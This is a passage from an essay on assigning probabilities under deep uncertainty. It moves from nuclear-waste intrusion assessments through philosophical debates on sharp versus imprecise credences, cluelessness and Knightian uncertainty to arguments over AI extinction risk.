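EPA followed the committee's advice on drilling at Yucca Mountain. Its 2001 standards required a test in which someone looking for water drills a single hole through the waste. But in 2004 a court found that EPA had departed from the committee's advice by ending the main assessment at 10,000 years, Nuclear Engineering International reported. For WIPP, EPA's *Criteria for the Certification and Re-Certification of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (1996) replaced the experts' imagined societies with fixed assumptions. Assessors had to base the rate of deep drilling on the region's drilling history. *Scope of performance assessments*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, also requires them to assume a 1-in-100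 chance of mining in each century. The chance of mining at least once in 10,000 years is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. EPA approved WIPP on this basis in 1998.

Fixed assumptions let everyone do the same calculation, but nobody has much reason to think that people in the year 9000 will drill as New Mexicans did in the twentieth century. The Yucca Mountain method avoids that problem, and it works if engineers can keep the harm from even a break-in tolerable. But someone still has to decide to test one narrow hole and not an open-pit mine, which is hard to justify without some view about which is more likely. The method would be of little use for misaligned superintelligence, because losing control could cause far more harm than people would tolerate.

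The 1995 committee's refusal to give a probability didn't settle the question, even for nuclear waste. Black (2001), in *Assessing the Probability of Inadvertent Human Intrusion*, turned to expert judgement again for two waste sites at the Nevada Test Site, because gathering more data could do little to reduce the uncertainty. The committee had much the same reason for refusing.

### Elga's pair of bets

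Philosophers have the same disagreement about beliefs in general. Adam Elga argues in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) that a rational person has a single credence in a claim even when the evidence is thin or strange. He imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Elga thinks you should have an exact credence that the next object will be toothpaste, even if no number seems to fit, because without one you might turn down a guaranteed profit.

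Suppose someone offers you two bets on a claim H, one right after the other. You know both are coming, and you will learn nothing about H in between.

| | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | You lose $10 | You win $15 |
| Bet B | You win $15 | You lose $10 |
| Both bets | You win $5 | You win $5 |

If your credence in H is *p*, the expected values in dollars are

$$EV(A) = 15 - 25p \qquad EV(B) = 25p - 10$$

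Bet A is worth taking if *p* is below 60%, and bet B if *p* is above 40%. Every credence meets at least one of these conditions, so anyone with a single number will take at least one bet.

Suppose your belief is a range from 10% to 80%. The expected value of A runs from a gain of $12.50 at the bottom of the range to a loss of $5 at the top. For B, it runs from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. Neither bet is clearly good, so it seems reasonable to refuse A and then B. You end up with nothing, when accepting both would have guaranteed you $5.

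A defender of ranges can reply that you should judge the two bets together. For every probability in the range, taking both is better than taking neither, so no sensible plan involves refusing both. Elga objects that you would then have to take B just because you turned down A a moment ago, although A can no longer affect what you win or lose. Someone with the same beliefs who had never heard of A would be free to refuse B.

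This is odd but tolerable, since people often keep to a plan because of how its parts fit together. Keeping to a plan is harder for an organisation in which different people make the decisions. Suppose a foundation can fund two research programmes, each of which costs $10 million and produces $25 million of benefits if it is needed. One will be needed if AI surpasses humans before 2045, and the other if it doesn't. Two committees with wide probability ranges could each turn down one programme, and the foundation would miss a guaranteed gain of $5 million.

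Elga shows at most that we should act as if we had a single number. Neither his argument nor the demand for coherence determines which number we should have.

### Joyce's case for ranges

James Joyce, who proved the earlier theorem about incoherent credences, thinks that a single number is often more precise than the evidence supports. *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010) gives the example of a coin whose bias could be anything. Someone who spreads her credence evenly over every possible bias gives heads a probability of 50%, which looks sensible. But she also has to treat every number of heads in 100 tosses, from 0 to 100, as equally likely. Her probability of getting fewer than 17 heads must then be exactly 17/101, slightly higher than the probability of rolling a one with a fair die. Joyce doubts that ignorance about a coin can justify such a specific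 opinion.

He would represent her belief with an imprecise probability, which is a set of credences instead of a single one. We can picture the set as a committee whose members each have a precise credence and revise it by Bayes' theorem when evidence comes in. The person definitely believes only what all the members agree on.

Each WIPP expert on the Southwest Team gave a range and said how likely the various probabilities in it were to be right. One gave a middle value of 20%, with a 1% chance that the right figure was below 1% and a 1% chance that it was above 80%. We can average a distribution like this, so it amounts to a single credence. Joyce's committee can't be averaged this way because its members have no weights.

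A range can still guide some decisions. Changing one row of Soares's calculation raised the chance of a Weak Dystopia from 3% to 12%. Suppose a precaution would remove this risk completely, and we value avoiding the outcome at $100 billion. The precaution is then worth $3 billion at the low end of the range and $12 billion at the high end. If it costs $2 billion, it is worth buying at both ends, and if it costs $20 billion, it isn't worth buying at either. If it costs $5 billion, the decision depends on where in the range the probability lies.

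To break the deadlock, we could judge each option by the member who expects it to go worst, use the middle of the range, or accept that either choice is reasonable. The first and last can each lead someone to refuse both of Elga's bets if she considers them one at a time. Using the middle of the range amounts to having a single number.

### Ranges that never move

A wide enough range also makes it impossible to learn from evidence. The astronomer in the first section found a gas that is 16 times as likely to appear on a living planet as on a lifeless one. The table shows what happens if she starts with a range and then finds a second, equally strong and independent sign of life.

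| Credence in life at the start | After the gas | After the second sign |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 97% |
| 1% to 50% | 14% to 94% | 72% to 99.6% |
| Every value between 0 and 100% | Every value between 0 and 100% | Every value between 0 and 100% |

In the second row, the first discovery raises both ends of the range and widens it, and the second narrows it. In the last row nothing changes, because however much evidence the astronomer collects, the committee always has a member who started out so sceptical that she is still close to zero.

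A person who responds to ignorance about superintelligence with a range from 0 to 100% fails the second of the four tests, which is whether evidence would change the belief. News about AI would affect her belief as little as it would affect the belief of someone certain of disaster, though she may seem more modest.

Statisticians can get around this by limiting how stubborn the committee members are. For the coin, suppose all the members treat their starting opinion as worth two tosses, but disagree about how those imaginary tosses landed. Before the first real toss, their probabilities for heads range from 0 to 100%. After ten heads in a row, they range from 10/12 to 12/12, or 83% to 100%, so the committee has learned despite starting in complete disagreement. But the choice of two tosses is arbitrary, like Carnap's λ. If we apply the same rule to technological species, of which we have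 seen only one, the probability that the next will be of our kind still ranges from 33% to 100%.

The ends of a range also need a justification. The Southwest Team concluded that the chance of a break-in lies between 1% and 25%, and a critic could ask why the range shouldn't be 0.5% to 30%. Rough limits may mislead people less than a single rough number does, but each limit is still an exact number, so a range doesn't solve the problem for someone who thinks that no exact number is justified.

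### Cluelessness and unawareness

The difficulty is greater when we ask whether an action will make the distant future better or worse. The philosopher James Lenman argued in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that we have almost no idea of the overall consequences of what we do. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler.

Hilary Greaves replied in *Cluelessness* (2016) that many unforeseeable effects needn't trouble us. If you help someone across the road, you may delay a few drivers, change which children they later conceive, and so alter history. But you have no more reason to expect a future tyrant if you help than if you don't, so these possibilities cancel out. She was more worried about cases where we have real reasons on both sides and don't know how to weigh them. Saving children's lives in a poor country, for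 instance, changes the size of its population, which could help or harm later generations in several ways. Any exact credence that the long-run effects are good, including 50%, then seems arbitrary.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in an essay for The Latecomer, shows how easily such reasons can point in either direction. He constructs an argument for starting a nuclear war, which people who want humanity to survive for a very long time usually want to prevent. He supposes that the war has a 5% chance of wiping us out, but otherwise makes the survivors more careful, so that the risk of extinction falls from 2% to 1.9% per century for the next 10,000 years. The chance of surviving those years is then 0.95 × 0.981¹⁰⁰, or 14.0%, compared with 13.3% without the war.

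Schwitzgebel doesn't want a nuclear war. He wants to show that we shouldn't trust this style of reasoning. We can see why by varying one of his numbers. By our calculation, the war improves our chances only if it reduces the risk to less than about 1.95% per century. At 1.96%, it makes them worse. Nobody can estimate the danger of a future century that precisely, so the argument can't tell us even whether the effect is good or bad. (The immediate deaths are a good reason to avoid the war in any case.)

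He goes on to argue that we should give no weight at all to the well-being of people a billion years from now, because an action's good effects are unlikely to last that long. If they have a 10% chance of lasting through each million years, the chance that they last a billion years is one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. But this argument depends on an estimate of how quickly effects fade, and he also argues that we can't predict such things. If some event this century could settle the future permanently, 10% would be far too low.

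Anthony DiGiovanni adds the problem of unawareness, which is that some of the possibilities that matter most may never have occurred to us. In *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance* (2025), he argues that we can't assume the unknown good and bad effects of an action cancel out, because the possibilities we have thought of aren't a fair sample of them all. He also separates the question of whether the outcome we aim for would make the future better from the question of whether our action would bring it about. Something overlooked by a person trying to prevent an AI takeover could reverse the answer to either question.

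He concludes that the long-run value of such an action is a wide range that includes zero. Suppose the range runs from −100 to +80 in arbitrary units. If we then discover a guaranteed extra benefit worth 1, the range becomes −99 to +81, and we still can't say whether to act. So the range doesn't mean that acting and not acting are equally good, because if they were, the extra benefit would make acting better. The example also shows a practical drawback of very wide ranges, which is that a small but real improvement makes no difference to the decision.

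Greaves and MacAskill reply to worries like this by arguing that what we should do depends on the evidence we have now, and that failing to think of a possibility is like any other kind of ignorance. They say we can put everything we haven't thought of into a catch-all and give it a probability and a value.

One of their own examples makes this harder to accept. They imagine someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future. He might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and never considered promoting science. The scientific revolution would have been in his catch-all, and he could not have worked out its value from anything he knew.

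DiGiovanni's argument is most convincing for questions about the total value of an action's consequences. It is less convincing for narrower questions, such as whether humans will survive until 2100. Answering that requires allowing for causes of extinction that nobody has imagined, but not putting a value on the next billion years.

### Refusing to give a number

The economist Frank Knight made the best-known argument for refusing to give numbers. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), he distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. A champagne maker doesn't know which of his bottles will burst, but he knows roughly how many will, so he can treat the losses as an ordinary cost. Someone starting a new kind of business can't do this, because there is no group of similar cases to count.

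Economists now call this Knightian uncertainty. Knight expected businesspeople to estimate how a decision would turn out and to judge how much to trust the estimate. He denied only that they could measure the chance the way an insurer can. He didn't claim that nobody can have a credence about a unique event, though people sometimes cite Knightian uncertainty to show this.

Keynes drew a similar line in *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), an article defending his book of almost the same name. He applied the word "uncertain" to matters such as the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and when a new invention would become obsolete, but not to roulette. He wrote that "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever" about such matters. He thought that because we still have to act, we fall back on conventions, such as assuming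 that the future will resemble the present or copying what most other people do. EPA's rule that future drilling at WIPP will resemble past drilling in the region is one such convention.

John Kay and Mervyn King, two British economists, defend a modern version of the view in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). They discuss Barack Obama's decision in 2011 about whether to send troops to a house in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might be living. His advisers' estimates of the chance that bin Laden was there ranged from about 40% to 95%. Obama later complained that such probabilities disguised the uncertainty instead of giving him useful information, and Kay and King agree. They recommend asking what is going on, looking for the account that best fits the facts, inviting others to challenge it, and choosing plans that will still work reasonably well if it is wrong.

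This is good advice, and someone who gives probabilities can follow it too. But Obama still had to judge whether bin Laden was likely enough to be in the house. If he thought success would do twice as much good as failure would do harm, sending the troops made sense only if the chance was above one in three. In Ramsey's sense he was making a bet, even if he never settled on a number. People who refuse to give probabilities about AI also have to decide whether to build it, fund it or regulate it.

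### Does deep uncertainty support calm?

In March 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen argued in a blog post, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, that nobody can foresee where AI will lead. He compared us to the people who saw the first printing presses and had no real idea of the changes they would bring. He thought extinction caused by AI was a distant possibility, but so was every other future anyone could describe, so we shouldn't be especially impressed by that one. He added that destruction is easier to describe than progress, so people who speculate about an open future for long enough tend to become pessimists. He favoured going ahead with AI.

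Scott Alexander replied within days in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). He describes the fallacy as arguing that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He asks us to suppose that astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. We would have no idea what was going to happen, but few people would find that reassuring.

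Alexander adds that past cases can't justify Cowen's calm, because the estimated risk again depends on the reference class. The risk looks very low if AI is compared with past inventions, none of which killed everyone, but very high if it is compared with the more intelligent species that replaced earlier human-like ones.

Cowen is right that any detailed story about the future is unlikely, but extinction is an outcome that many such stories could share, so it can be much more likely than any one of them. If there were a thousand possible detailed futures, each with a probability of 0.1%, and 200 of them ended in extinction, the probability of extinction would be 20%. Nobody knows whether the right number is 200 or two, which is a reason to doubt anyone who is sure of either disaster or safety.

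Cowen also favoured going ahead because he thought the United States couldn't stop AI by itself and China might take the lead if Americans tried. Those could be good reasons even if the risk were high. But they are forecasts about the effects of a pause, so if deep uncertainty undermines predictions of disaster, it should undermine these forecasts too.

An event with no calculable probability isn't necessarily unlikely. Keynes wasn't predicting peace when he put a European war on his list of such events in February 1937, and the war began two and a half years later. The Yucca Mountain committee refused to give a probability for a break-in, but it didn't think one was unlikely, and it asked the engineers to assume that one would happen.

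If officials leave an outcome out of a cost-benefit calculation because nobody can give its probability, they get the same total as if they had given it a probability of zero. They can avoid this without inventing a number. They can test a plan against the outcome, as the committee proposed, or work out how likely the outcome would have to be to change the decision. They would then still have to judge whether the real chance is above or below that threshold, but this is easier than choosing an exact probability. Narayanan and Kapoor, who also reject such numbers as a basis for policy, prefer measures that help across a range of risks.
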